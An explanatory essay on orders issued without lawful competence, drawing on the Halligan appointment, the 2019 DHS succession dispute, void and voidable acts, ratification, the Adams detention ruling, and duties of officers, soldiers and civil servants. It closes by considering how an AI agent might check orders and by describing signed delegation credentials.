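In September 2025 Bondi appointed Lindsey Halligan as interim US attorney for the Eastern District of Virginia. Halligan had been a White House aide and a personal lawyer to Trump, and had never worked as a prosecutor. Within weeks she obtained indictments against two of Trump's adversaries, former FBI director James Comey on charges of lying to Congress and New York attorney general Letitia James on charges of bank fraud. Both denied the charges. The dispute over whether Halligan lawfully held the office was separate from the merits of the cases and depended on the order of events. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* (2025) describes most of those events.

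| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | The US attorney leaves and the office falls vacant |
| 21 January | The acting Attorney General appoints Erik Siebert as interim US attorney for 120 days |
| May | The 120 days end, and the district's judges appoint Siebert to continue |
| 20 September | Siebert leaves |
| 22 September | Bondi appoints Halligan for 120 days |
| 25 September | Halligan obtains the indictment of Comey |
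| 30 September | The time limit for charging Comey runs out |
| October | Halligan obtains the indictment of James |
| 31 October | Bondi gives Halligan a second position, backdated to 22 September, and approves her work on both indictments |
| 24 November | Judge Cameron McGowan Currie dismisses both indictments |

If an interim appointment under section 546 expires, the district court may appoint someone to serve until the vacancy is filled. The section has no express rule on whether the Attorney General may then make another appointment.

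The Justice Department took this silence to mean that the Attorney General can make any number of 120-day appointments while the office has no Senate-confirmed holder. In its view, it therefore did not matter that Siebert had already served one. Comey and James argued that the Attorney General gets a total of 120 days per vacancy, after which only the judges can choose an interim US attorney.

Lawfare explains that the case went to Currie, who normally sits in South Carolina, because the district's own judges had an interest in who makes these appointments. She agreed with the defendants that the 120 days began with Siebert's appointment in January, and that the power to appoint passed to the district court when they ended in May. That power did not return to the Attorney General when Siebert left. Halligan therefore never held the office, and Currie set aside everything that followed from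 her appointment.

The strongest point for Currie's reading is that the alternative would let an executive appoint one interim prosecutor after another and so bypass both the judges and the Senate. Chief Judge Albert Diaz asked whether a "nefarious, ne'er-do-well executive" could do this when the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit heard the government's appeal on 15 September 2026. According to The Daily Beast's *Goon Grilled by Judges Over Trump's Beauty Queen Prosecutor*, which relays other outlets' reports of the hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that one could, but said that this administration had no incentive to do so. The government can reply that Congress could easily have written "once" into the section and did not. The Straits Times' *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases* (2026), a Reuters report, also reports the Justice Department's complaint that Currie's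 reading would wrongly limit the Attorney General's choice of leaders for 94 prosecutors' offices.

The department also argued that the indictments could stand even if the appointment was void. Law&Crime's *DOJ refuses to take 'strong medicine'* reports its main argument that a prosecutor only has to be an "attorney for the government", not a US attorney, to obtain an indictment. Bondi could have made Halligan a special attorney, which would have let her present the same evidence to the same grand juries. On this view, Bondi merely cited the wrong statute, and the defendants were not harmed by what the department called a "paperwork mistake".

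Bondi tried to correct that mistake with an order of 31 October, which made Halligan a special attorney as of 22 September and approved what she had done since. Such later approval, or ratification, can be valid only if the person approving had the power to act both when the original act took place and when it was approved. Currie doubted that Bondi could rewrite a past appointment, and held that Bondi could not have authorized Halligan to present the cases at the time of the indictments, because Halligan was not then a government attorney. Otherwise, Currie wrote in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, the government could send "any private citizen off the street" into the grand jury room and approve it afterwards.

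In Comey's case, the time limit for charging him had also passed by 31 October. The government relied on a rule that gives it six more months after a court dismisses an indictment. Currie replied that no court had dismissed an indictment by that date. Law&Crime's *Pam Bondi's time travel meant she 'obtained and signed' Comey, James indictments* reports that the department maintained in its reply on appeal that Bondi could have obtained the indictment herself on the day she gave her approval.

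The government could plausibly have appointed Halligan another way, as it claims, but that does not show that it did. Law&Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report* describes a brief in which Comey's lawyers made this point, arguing that the government cannot prosecute someone through a person who has no right to exercise its authority. The weakness in their position is that the grand juries would probably have heard the same evidence either way. Currie thought the defect too serious for that to matter, because Halligan had presented both cases alone and no other prosecutor had signed the indictments.

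By late November 2026 the Fourth Circuit had not ruled, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump DOJ Chief Vows 'We Will Not Back Down'*. Foretek (2026), in *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*, reported that two of the three judges seemed to think the appointment doomed the cases, but questions at a hearing are weak evidence of how a court will rule. Currie dismissed the indictments without prejudice, so the government can seek new ones, although Comey says it is now too late to charge him. CBS News reported that by the time the department appealed in December 2025, it had tried and failed twice to indict James again.

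A check of Halligan's title on 25 September 2025 would have found an order by the Attorney General, made three days earlier, appointing her for 120 days. Nothing in the order was suspicious. To see the problem, a checker would have needed to know that Siebert had been appointed in January, that his appointment had expired in May and that the judges had decided to keep him on. The checker would then have had to decide whether section 546 allows a second appointment, which is still in dispute more than a year later. A system could reasonably have flagged the order as doubtful that day, but it could not have looked up whether the appointment was valid.

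The later records would also have been misleading. An entry based on Bondi's October order would list Halligan as a special attorney on 25 September, although nobody had given her that position at the time. After Currie's ruling, Halligan continued to call herself US attorney in court documents. Another judge accused her of "masquerading" as one. She stepped aside on 20 January 2026, by which time her 120 days would have expired even on the department's reading.

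### The Homeland Security succession

Halligan's case depended on an unclear statute. The 2019 problem at the US Department of Homeland Security arose because a secretary had changed one part of a document but not another.

The department's succession rules, set out in Delegation 00106, covered two situations separately. If the secretary died, resigned or could not do the job, the successor came from a list in an executive order President Obama issued in 2016. If the secretary was unavailable during a disaster or catastrophic emergency, the secretary's powers went to officials listed in Annex A of the delegation. The annex was meant to keep the department running when the secretary might still be in office but out of reach.

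Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen resigned in April 2019. Shortly before she left, she replaced the list in Annex A with one that put the head of Customs and Border Protection third. Kevin McAleenan held that post, and he became acting secretary because one of the two posts above his was already vacant and the other was about to be. But Nielsen had not changed the clause on resignations, which still referred to the executive order rather than Annex A.

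In August 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in decision B-331650 that the wrong official had taken over. Its reasoning went as follows:

1. Nielsen resigned, so the clause on resignations applied.
2. That clause referred to the list in the executive order.
3. The first person on that list who was then serving in a Senate-confirmed post was Christopher Krebs, the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. He, and not McAleenan, should have become acting secretary.
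4. In November 2019 McAleenan amended the document so that Annex A also governed resignations, and he changed the list again. Since he was not the acting secretary, he had no power to do either.
5. Chad Wolf took over from McAleenan under the amended list, so Wolf's succession was invalid too. The same was true of Kenneth Cuccinelli, who was performing the duties of deputy secretary under later changes to the document.

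The department rejected this and asked the GAO to withdraw its decision. Congress had given secretaries the power to designate their own order of succession. In her order, Nielsen cited that power and said she was designating "the order of succession for the Secretary". The department argued that she had replaced the whole order of succession, not only the emergency list. She had also sworn McAleenan in herself, which left little doubt that she wanted him to succeed her. The GAO refused to reconsider because, in its view, the text of the document as amended was decisive, whatever Nielsen had meant to do.

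The department's account of what Nielsen wanted is convincing. Her intent may not be enough, though, because everyone else must be able to tell from a rule of succession who is in charge, and they cannot be expected to know what a departing secretary had in mind. The GAO is not a court and its decision did not bind the department, but federal judges reached the same conclusion in *Casa de Maryland v. Wolf* and *Batalla Vidal v. Wolf* later in 2020. As in Halligan's case, the government had another option. The President could have named McAleenan acting secretary under the Vacancies Act, since the Senate had confirmed him for his customs post, but the department did not rely on such an appointment.

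To find the mistake in April 2019, a checker would have had to read Nielsen's amendment, which names Annex A and looks complete on its own, then the rest of Delegation 00106 to see when the annex applied, and then the executive order. It would also have needed to know why Nielsen was leaving, because a disaster and a resignation led to different lists, and which posts on the executive order's list had a Senate-confirmed holder that day. All of this was written down somewhere, and none of it required judging politics or motives. But a register that copied the department's announcements would have listed McAleenan as acting secretary.

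An order from Wolf in 2020 would have been harder to check. Under the document then in use, Annex A governed resignations, and Wolf's post was in the right place on the list. A checker with only that version would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, it would have had to ask who made the November amendment and whether that person was lawfully acting secretary at the time, which would have required the version in force on the day Nielsen left.

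## What an invalid order does, and what those who carry it out must check

Suppose the berthing office learns on 11 June that the minister revoked the harbour director's delegation on 9 June. The director therefore lacked competence to order the four-day closure signed on 10 June. The office cannot assume from this that it may ignore the closure and let ships leave, because an order made without competence can still affect what other people may lawfully do, and a minister, a court or a legislature may later uphold it. There are also legal rules about which defects a recipient should have noticed.

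### Void and voidable

A void act never has legal effect, while a voidable act has effect until a court sets it aside. If the director's closure is void, a captain who sails on 11 June breaks no binding order, but if it is voidable, the captain has to stay in port until a court sets it aside.

According to Forsyth's *The legal effect of unlawful administrative acts* (2001), English judges have described unlawful official acts both as void and as effective until a court quashes them. In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), Lord Reid said that a decision made without regard to natural justice is void, and the Anisminic ruling depended on the Commission's decision being no decision at all. But in *Smith v East Elloe Rural District Council* (1956), where a landowner challenged a compulsory purchase years after the six-week time limit, Lord Radcliffe said that an unlawful order "bears no brand of invalidity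 on its forehead" and is as effective as a perfect one unless someone gets a court to quash it. Forsyth concludes that unlawful acts are "theoretically void yet functionally voidable".

An invalid order can still have practical effect because of the rules about going to court. A court quashes an order only if a person with the right to sue does so in time, and even then it may decide not to. Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, gives the example of planning permission for a house. If a court quashes the permission, the house never had it, and the council can act against the house. If nobody sues, the owner keeps the house. A council that regrets its own permission probably has to go to court before treating it as unlawful, unless the permission is a nullity on its face.

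Scholars still disagree about whether an unlawful order has any legal effect before a court invalidates it. Elliott and Murray (2025), in *In Defence of Classical Administrative Law*, defend the view that unlawful acts are void from the start. *The Standard Theory of Administrative Unlawfulness* rejects that view and argues that unlawfulness gives a court a duty to invalidate the act, which may have legal effect until then. The difference matters to a clerk who ignores the closure order and turns out to be right about the delegation. The order the clerk ignored was in force on the second view but never had legal force on the classical one. Either way, the clerk took a risk, because nobody could be sure whether the order was valid until a court ruled.

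Judges have often dealt with the conflict by presuming that an official act is valid until someone successfully challenges it. Forsyth objects that this forces people who cannot afford to sue to accept whatever an apparent authority tells them, and that it could let a court convict someone of breaking a byelaw that nobody had the power to make. He also argues in principle that if an ultra vires act is valid for a while, some rule must give officials the power to do it, and no statute gives them a general power to make unlawful decisions. Someone who thinks unlawful acts are only voidable would reject this last objection, but the first two do not depend on it.

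### The second actor

Forsyth proposes looking at the powers of the "second actor", meaning whoever acts on the order. On his theory, the director's closure is void, but it exists as a fact and people rely on it. If the harbour police fine a captain for leaving, the fine is valid as long as they had the power to impose it despite the void closure. That depends on the law that lets them issue fines. The fine fails if that law punishes leaving a port that is "lawfully closed", but it may stand if the law punishes leaving while a closure notice is on display.

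In two English cases, the outcome depended on whether the statute required a valid order or only a formally valid one. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Head* (1959), a man was convicted of having sex with a woman confined to an institution as a "mental defective", then a legal category. The offence required a valid confinement, and the medical certificates behind hers were defective, so the conviction could not stand. In *R v Wicks* (1997), the accused had disobeyed a planning authority's enforcement notice and wanted to argue at his trial that the notice was invalid. The House of Lords held that the statute required only a formally valid notice, so the conviction stood whether or not the authority had good legal grounds for the notice.

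Statutes sometimes say whether a defect makes an act invalid. Under the Marriage Act 1949, a wedding in a registered building is valid even if nobody properly certified the building as a place of worship. But a couple who knowingly marry on an expired certificate are not married, so the effect of a defect can depend on whether the people involved know about it.

Most statutes have no such rule, so courts have to infer one. In *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), a case about a conviction for smoking on a train, the Lord Chancellor distinguished general rules from orders addressed to one person. Someone may first learn of a byelaw when the police charge them with breaking it, so they should normally be able to argue at trial that it is invalid. There is less reason to let someone challenge an order at that stage if it was addressed to them and they had a clear opportunity to appeal.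 Forsyth suggests that courts should be more willing to uphold a later act if the legislature plainly meant people to rely on the earlier one and undoing everything would cause serious injustice, but less willing if upholding the later act would infringe human rights.

Forsyth admits that these suggestions are less concrete than he would like. This is the theory's main weakness for anyone who has to act before a court rules, because it identifies the question but often leaves the answer uncertain. Its critics Fleming and Robb took it to protect anyone who reasonably relied on an unlawful act. Forsyth replied that it does not, and pointed to a prison governor who calculated a prisoner's release date in good faith, using the law as it then stood. The courts later said that the law had been misunderstood, and the prisoner recovered damages for 59 extra days in prison.

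Public bodies often have less freedom than private people to ignore an invalid decision. In South Africa's *Oudekraal* case (2004), a landowner wanted to build on the slopes near Table Mountain under an old official approval, which the city of Cape Town treated as invalid. The Supreme Court of Appeal agreed that the approval was invalid but held that the city could not disregard it until a court set it aside. According to Mahlangu's doctoral thesis on the case (2020), the court did not base this rule on a presumption of validity or on the distinction between void and voidable acts, and rejected both as explanations. A city employee who had found the flaw would have been right about the law, but the proper next step was to ask a court to set the approval aside.

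### Three ways to rescue a defective act

People who deal with an office can rarely investigate how its holder got the job. The de facto officer doctrine protects them by upholding some acts of a person who appears to hold an office, even if the appointment later proves defective. Without it, a mistake in a registrar's appointment could put hundreds of marriages in doubt. *Unconstitutional Statutes and De Facto Officers* calls the doctrine one of several "salvage" doctrines that courts need because they treat an unconstitutional statute as void from the start. A court could avoid needing them by declaring the statute invalid only for the future.

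The US Supreme Court limited the de facto officer doctrine in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886). The Tennessee legislature had created a board of commissioners to run a county, and the board issued bonds to buy railway shares. The state's highest court then held that the legislature could not create the board. A bondholder argued that the commissioners had at least been de facto officers, so the county had to pay. The Supreme Court disagreed because a de facto officer must occupy an office that legally exists, and the commissioners' office never had.

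*Ryder v. United States* (1995) set another limit on the doctrine. James Ryder, a member of the Coast Guard, appealed his court-martial conviction to a military court. The Transportation Department's general counsel had appointed two of its judges, which the Constitution did not allow. Ryder objected while his case was still before them. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the doctrine could not defeat such a timely challenge, and that Ryder was entitled to a hearing before properly appointed judges. A recipient who notices such a defect and reports it promptly may therefore help the affected person object in time.

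The doctrine mainly repairs defects in an official's title to the office and does not add to the office's powers. If the harbour director's own appointment had been flawed, the doctrine might have made valid the orders that any harbour director could give. It would not ordinarily make the closure valid, because even a properly appointed director needed a delegation from the minister to close the port.

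Ratification can repair a defect of competence. The minister could close the port for 14 days herself, so she could perhaps approve the director's closure on 12 June and make it valid from the start. She would need the power to close the port both when the director closed it and when she approved the closure. The attempt to ratify Lindsey Halligan's indictments failed because it did not meet this requirement.

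Time limits can make that requirement strict. In *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the commission asked the Supreme Court to hear a case without the necessary permission from the Solicitor General, who represents the government there. He gave permission after the filing deadline, and the Court dismissed the case because he could no longer file it himself by then. Statutes can also rule out ratification. Under the Vacancies Act, if someone who is not a valid acting officer performs certain duties reserved for the holder of a vacant office, those actions cannot be ratified later.

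Later approval can also be unfair to people who relied on the law as it was. If a captain sailed on 11 June, when the closure was invalid, ratifying it on 12 June would turn an innocent voyage into a breach. Courts are generally reluctant to let ratification take away rights that others acquired in the meantime.

A legislature can go further because it can change the law that made an order defective and apply the change retrospectively. *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, a paper from the British think tank Policy Exchange, cites the War Damage Act 1965 as a precedent. British forces had destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army, and the House of Lords later held that the company was entitled to compensation. The Act removed that entitlement retrospectively. The paper defends Parliament's use of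 the same power after the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Gerry Adams.

### The detention of Gerry Adams

Detention without trial returned to Northern Ireland in August 1971. From 1972, a suspect could first be held under an interim custody order, but had to be released after 28 days unless the Chief Constable referred the case to a commissioner, who could order further detention. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) records that a minister of state, a rank below the Secretary of State, signed the order for Adams on 21 July 1973. Adams tried to escape that Christmas Eve and again the following July. In 1975 courts sentenced him to 18 months for the first attempt and a further three years for the second.

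On 4 July 1974, before either trial, J. B. E. Hutton, legal adviser to the Attorney General, gave an opinion on the planned prosecution of Adams and three others for the Christmas Eve attempt. He thought a court would probably hold that an order was valid only if the Secretary of State had personally considered the case. The prosecution went ahead. Adams learned of the opinion only in October 2009, after it was disclosed under the rule that opened certain government papers after 30 years. He got permission to appeal after the deadline in 2017, lost in Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal in 2018, and won in the Supreme Court on 13 May 2020.

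The legislation dealt with making and signing an order in separate paragraphs. One let the Secretary of State make an order if "it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone is suspected of involvement in terrorism. The other let a junior minister sign "an interim custody order of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous Court, reasoned as follows:

1. The separation had to be deliberate, since the drafter could easily have put both tasks in one paragraph.
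2. A junior minister who made an order and then signed it would be signing his own order, not one "of the Secretary of State".
3. The power was momentous, because it could keep someone in custody without trial and possibly without limit. This was evidence that Parliament wanted the Secretary of State to decide.
4. The workload was manageable. Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every order personally.

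The Carltona principle, which lets officials and junior ministers act for a minister, therefore did not apply. Both sides accepted that the Secretary of State had not considered the case, so the order was invalid. Adams had been convicted of attempting to escape from lawful custody, and his convictions failed for the same reason as the conviction in *Head*, because his custody was not lawful.

Policy Exchange's *Legislating about Gerry Adams and Carltona* argues that the Court misread the legislation and put the Carltona principle in doubt. The concern about predictability is reasonable, because Lord Kerr's provisional view was that no presumption favours the principle, so a recipient may have to study the wording of each statute and the importance of the power. But the Court's interpretation was plausible, since Hutton had reached much the same reading in 1974.

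Parliament responded with sections 46 and 47 of the *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023*, the main parts of which took effect on 18 November 2023. Section 46 treats the junior ministers who could sign custody orders as having always had the power to make them, so no order or detention counts as ever having been unlawful just because one of them made the decision. Section 47 stops most court cases that rely on the defect, except certain pending attempts to quash convictions. It also rules out miscarriage-of-justice compensation for convictions that courts reversed solely because of the defect.

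The next government planned to repeal both sections through a remedial order, a faster way to amend legislation that breaches human rights. Some critics questioned whether ministers had the power to do this, but a parliamentary committee thought they did. In October 2025, the UK Government's *The Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 (Remedial) Order 2025* dropped the repeal and left the matter to a new bill. According to the Oxford Law Faculty's *Professor Richard Ekins' research plays pivotal role in Troubles legislation reform*, clauses 89 and 90 of that bill replace the two sections but keep their intended effect.

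The ministerial statement on those clauses, UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), argues that the grounds for detaining Adams were sound and that the Secretary of State would have made the same decision. That may be true, but it does not show that he made one. The statement also attributes the ruling to the lack of the Secretary of State's signature, when the actual defect was that he had not considered the case himself. An AI agent that relied on the statement would look for a missing signature, which is easier to find than a lack of personal consideration but was the wrong defect.

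The bill is not yet law. In May 2026, the Northern Ireland Secretary, Hilary Benn, still considered the custody-order clauses necessary after a Supreme Court ruling on other parts of the 2023 Act (Hansard, *Supreme Court Dillon Judgment*, 2026). MPs passed the bill by 330 votes to 178 in October (The Irish Times, *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict*, 2026), and it then passed its second reading in the House of Lords (The Irish Times, *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment*, 2026). London Business News' *Lords accused of risking veterans’ protection as Troubles legislation faces fresh threat* reports that it must complete every stage by 29 April 2027.

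The government treated the detention as lawful in 1973, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that it had been unlawful, and Parliament declared in 2023 that the junior minister's role had never made it unlawful. Anyone checking whether the order was valid therefore needs to know the date of the law they are applying as well as the date of the order.

### Officers who carry out an order

The guards who held Adams did not decide to detain him. Courts have long had to decide whether people who carry out an order are liable when whoever gave it had no power to do so. In the *Case of the Marshalsea* (1612), an English court for disputes involving the royal household had a man arrested in a case where neither side belonged to the household. He sued for false imprisonment and won. A court's order protects the officers who carry it out, even if the court made a mistake, but only if the court had jurisdiction,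 meaning the legal power to decide that kind of case.

This rule is hard on a bailiff, who has to know the limits of the court's power and may have to pay if he gets them wrong. Parliament later softened it for constables through the Constables Protection Act 1750, which can protect a constable who obeys a magistrate's warrant even if the magistrate had no jurisdiction. A person he wrongly arrests may then have to seek compensation from someone else.

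The US Supreme Court adopted a more protective rule for tax officers in *Erskine v. Hohnbach* (1871). A collector had seized goods to enforce a tax assessment that the owner considered wrong. The Court held that an officer who carries out an order is protected if the issuer had jurisdiction over the subject and the order was facially valid, meaning that a recipient could see no defect in the order itself. Mistakes in the assessment did not matter because the collector had no power to revise it.

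Suppose the clerk in the berthing office holds a ship back under the director's four-day closure, and its owner sues. The order looks regular, which satisfies the second of *Erskine*'s conditions, but the director had no power to close the port, so the first may not be met. Under the strict *Marshalsea* approach, the clerk would probably be liable. The rule in *Erskine* is best suited to orders that are wrong in substance, and does not always cover orders the issuer had no power to give.

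Captain George Little of the US Navy had no such protection in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the seizure of American ships sailing *to* French ports. The Navy Secretary's instructions also covered ships coming *from* those ports. Little seized the *Flying Fish*, a Danish vessel that had left a French port, and the Supreme Court made him pay damages, which Congress later reimbursed. Chief Justice John Marshall had at first wanted to excuse an officer who followed instructions, but he concluded that instructions could not make an unlawful seizure lawful. Little could have found the discrepancy by comparing his instructions with the statute, but ignoring instructions from his own government would also have been risky.

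### Soldiers

Military law accepts that soldiers cannot examine every order before they obey it. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a guide for lawyers who advise American service members, reproduces the relevant parts of the 2024 *Manual for Courts-Martial*. The officer who gives an order must have authority to give it, which can come from law, regulation, military custom or another order. A general order, which applies across a command or an entire service, is unlawful if it exceeds the issuer's authority.

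The manual therefore treats competence as part of lawfulness, but it also lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. A soldier disobeys such an order "at the subordinate's peril". The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The harbour closure is not patently illegal, and neither are most orders whose only fault is that the issuer lacked the competence to give them.

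The two mistakes a soldier can make have different consequences:

- If the soldier obeys an unlawful order and faces prosecution for it, obedience is a defence unless the soldier knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.
- If the soldier refuses an order that proves lawful, the punishment can be severe. For wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer, the maximum is five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime.

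A soldier who correctly refuses an order that exceeded the officer's authority has not committed the offence of disobeying a lawful command. But the soldier has to be right, and a military judge usually decides that only after the refusal. Ghiotto's *(Un)lawful Orders* (2024) describes a service member who refused an anthrax vaccination, argued unsuccessfully that the order was unlawful, and received 30 days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. Ghiotto argues that service members lack the tools to judge difficult legal questions, and that a plausible legal justification from the president would give even an order to kill a political rival a "gloss of lawfulness". The concern is reasonable, although an order to murder someone is much easier to recognise as wrong than one that exceeds an officer's delegated authority.

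The military rules also draw a small distinction between title and competence. A judge normally decides whether an order was lawful, but the manual's commentary suggests that this may be a question of fact when the only dispute is whether the person who gave the order held a certain position at the time. A change of commander does not end a general order, so a recipient should not assume that the order has lapsed because its issuer has left.

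The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* does not require subordinates to "screen the orders of superiors for questionable points of legality". They may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge that it is not. But they must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people.

### Civil servants and the presumption of regularity

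Under section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act, civil servants are personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. A civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful must promptly tell their immediate superior. If the superior upholds the order and the doubt remains, the civil servant must raise it with the next superior up. If that person also confirms the order, the civil servant must carry it out but is no longer responsible for its lawfulness. They can ask for the confirmation in writing.

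Even a confirmed order does not oblige a civil servant to violate human dignity or to commit what they can recognise as a criminal or administrative offence. If an emergency leaves no time to consult the next superior, the immediate superior's instruction is enough.

This duty to object, known as *Remonstration*, works well for doubts about competence because the civil servant does not have to prove that the order is invalid. In the harbour case, a clerk could ask whether the delegation was still in force, and one call to the ministry would probably answer the question. Confirmation settles who is responsible for the order but does not make it valid. If the next superior up is also unaware of the revocation and confirms the order, the clerk may be free of responsibility even though the order was issued without competence.

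Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* points out that US law protects federal employees who refuse illegal orders, but that most employees don't know this. The statute covers refusing an order that would require the employee to violate a law, rule or regulation. It applies more clearly to an order to falsify accounts than to one that merely exceeds the issuer's powers, because the employee might carry out the second order without breaking any rule.

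American courts also apply a presumption of regularity, which holds that officials have properly performed their duties unless there is clear evidence that they have not. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the government tried to undo its own sale of patents seized from Germans during the First World War, arguing that the official who authorised the terms had not known the relevant facts. The Supreme Court presumed that he had. The presumption is a rule about proof and does not give an official a power he lacks. It would be a poor reason for anyone who has seen the minister's letter of 9 June to obey the director, since the letter is clear evidence that the delegation had ended.

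### What carries over to an AI agent

These rules require a recipient to notice quite different things.

| Rule | What the recipient has to notice | If the order proves invalid |
|---|---|---|
| *Marshalsea* (1612) | Whether the court had power over this kind of case | The officer is liable if it had none |
| *Little v. Barreme* (1804) | Whether the instructions went beyond the statute | The officer is liable |
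| *Erskine v. Hohnbach* (1871) | Defects visible in the order itself | The officer is protected if the issuer had jurisdiction |
| US military law | What the soldier knows, and what a person of ordinary sense would recognise | Obedience is usually a defence |
| German civil service law | Any doubt of their own about lawfulness | The civil servant is not responsible if a higher superior confirmed the order, with exceptions |

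An AI agent has no money to pay damages and cannot go to prison, so the threat of liability that might have made Captain Little compare his instructions with the statute has no effect on it. But liability also serves to compensate the person harmed, and a shipowner whose ship is wrongly held in port loses as much when an agent holds it as when a clerk does. A legal system that lets agents carry out orders therefore has to decide who pays, whether that is the office that uses the agent, the official who gave the order or the company that supplied the software.

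The case for checking only the face of an order is also weaker for an AI agent. A seventeenth-century bailiff at someone's door could not go back to read the court's files, but an agent with access to a statute and a register can compare them with an order in seconds. That comparison would have exposed the defect in the director's seven-day closure, so the bailiff's limits seem a poor reason to excuse an agent that missed it.

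But *Erskine* also rests on a division of work, and that reason still applies. The collector enforced the assessment and had no power to revise it. If every agent that received an order acted on its own reading of the law, one office could treat a closure as valid while another treated it as invalid. An agent can have a duty to look for defects without the power to decide what happens when it finds one.

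The military test of what a person of ordinary sense would have known needs a different benchmark for an agent. A sensible one would be what a careful check of the records available to it at the time would have shown. By that standard, an agent should have caught the seven-day closure but could not be expected to catch the four-day one, because the register was wrong until 12 June. It also could not be expected to catch the defect in Adams's order from the signature, because the 1974 warning about the legislation was in a confidential opinion and the order did not show whether the Secretary of State had considered the case.

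The German procedure transfers most easily to an AI agent because it does not depend on punishment or require certainty. The agent can report a specific doubt and keep a record of the reply. It would need a threshold for raising doubts, because if it queried every imaginable defect, officials would soon confirm orders without reading the queries. It would also need to ask the right person. For example, the director can confirm that he signed the closure, but only the ministry can reliably confirm that he still had the power to order it.

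Under the second actor theory, an agent's operators could also check, before any order arrives, whether the berthing office may hold ships back whenever someone posts a closure notice or only when the closure is valid. If a notice is enough, the office might be acting lawfully when it follows the director's order, even though he had no power to give it. If the statute requires a valid closure, the office has no power to hold a ship under his invalid order, and the agent has to check the delegation more carefully.

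## Signed delegations that travel with an order

The harbour director's closure order could reach the berthing office with the minister's delegation attached, signed with the minister's key. The agent would then have evidence of the director's power as well as his identity. *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization* (Farrell, Housley and Turner, 2010) calls this "push", and uses "pull" for when the recipient fetches the evidence from a repository. With push, the recipient doesn't have to search for the evidence or open another connection to get it, and it receives only what it needs for the decision.

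### Identity certificates, attribute certificates and delegation credentials

An identity certificate links a public key to a name. An attribute certificate links its holder to facts such as a role, group membership or security clearance, and contains no key. Farrell and colleagues compare identity certificates to passports, which last for years and are hard to get, and attribute certificates to entry visas, which usually come from a different authority and expire sooner.

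They give two reasons for keeping a person's identity and permissions in separate documents. Permissions usually change more often than a name and key, so a combined certificate would need replacing whenever a permission changed. Also, a body that checks identities, such as a company that verifies passports, seldom knows who is allowed to do something like close a port.

A delegation credential is a digitally signed statement that one party has given another a defined power. An attribute certificate can also state a permission. The main difference is that delegation credentials can form chains, in which the holder of a power signs part of it over to someone else. Farrell and colleagues require the recipient to trust the issuer of each attribute certificate directly, and advise against chains of these certificates because they are complex to manage.

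| Document | Signer in the port example | Statement | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity certificate | A certificate authority | This key belongs to the person named | Authenticity |
| Attribute certificate | The ministry's personnel office | That person is harbour director | Title |
| Delegation credential | The minister | The harbour director may close the port for up to 5 days | Competence |

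### The "speaks for" relation

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) presents a logic for deciding whether a computer should grant a request made directly or on another's behalf. In this logic, "A says s" means that A, which can be a person, an office or a cryptographic key, makes the statement s. "A speaks for B" means that whenever A says s, B counts as saying it too.

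The agent could use this rule to get from a signature to the minister:

1. The director's key says "the port is closed". The agent knows this because the signature on the order matches the key.
2. The key speaks for the director, according to his identity certificate.
3. So the director says "the port is closed".
4. The director speaks for the minister about port closures, according to the delegation.
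5. So the minister says "the port is closed".

If the agent's instructions are to treat the port as closed when the minister says so, it should now treat it as closed. Lord Greene reasoned similarly in the *Carltona* case, where he treated an official's decision as the minister's own.

The words "about port closures" in the fourth line limit the delegation. Without them, "speaks for" would cover every statement, and the director could also set the ministry's budget. The capacity in which someone speaks matters too. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, describe a system, built on the same relation, that can represent a person acting in an adopted role. With it, an agent could distinguish what the director signs as harbour director from what he signs as a private boat owner.

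### Checking a chain step by step

In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999) put limits into credentials. SPKI, or Simple Public Key Infrastructure, is an experimental design that was not presented as an Internet standard. They argued that a program almost never needs a person's name to make a decision. It needs to know whether whoever controls a key may do something, so an SPKI credential can give a power directly to a key.

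Their example is a firewall that protects a network of US Defense Department computers. If the firewall kept a list of everyone with access, the list would be huge, and the Army and Navy would each need permission to edit parts of it. Instead, the firewall could store one entry, which lets the Secretary of Defense's key delegate access. The Secretary would sign credentials for subordinates, who would sign credentials for theirs, down to an enlisted man who could use one protocol but not pass that permission on. The firewall could then be a sealed device small enough to hold in one hand.

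Each SPKI credential comes down to five fields: the issuer (I), the subject who receives the power (S), whether the subject may delegate it (D), the authorization itself (A) and the dates of validity (V). A program can combine two credentials into one:

(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

The symbol ∩ means what both have in common. The rule applies only if the subject of the first credential issued the second (S₁ = I₂), the first allows delegation (D₁ = true), and the two credentials overlap in both authorizations and dates.

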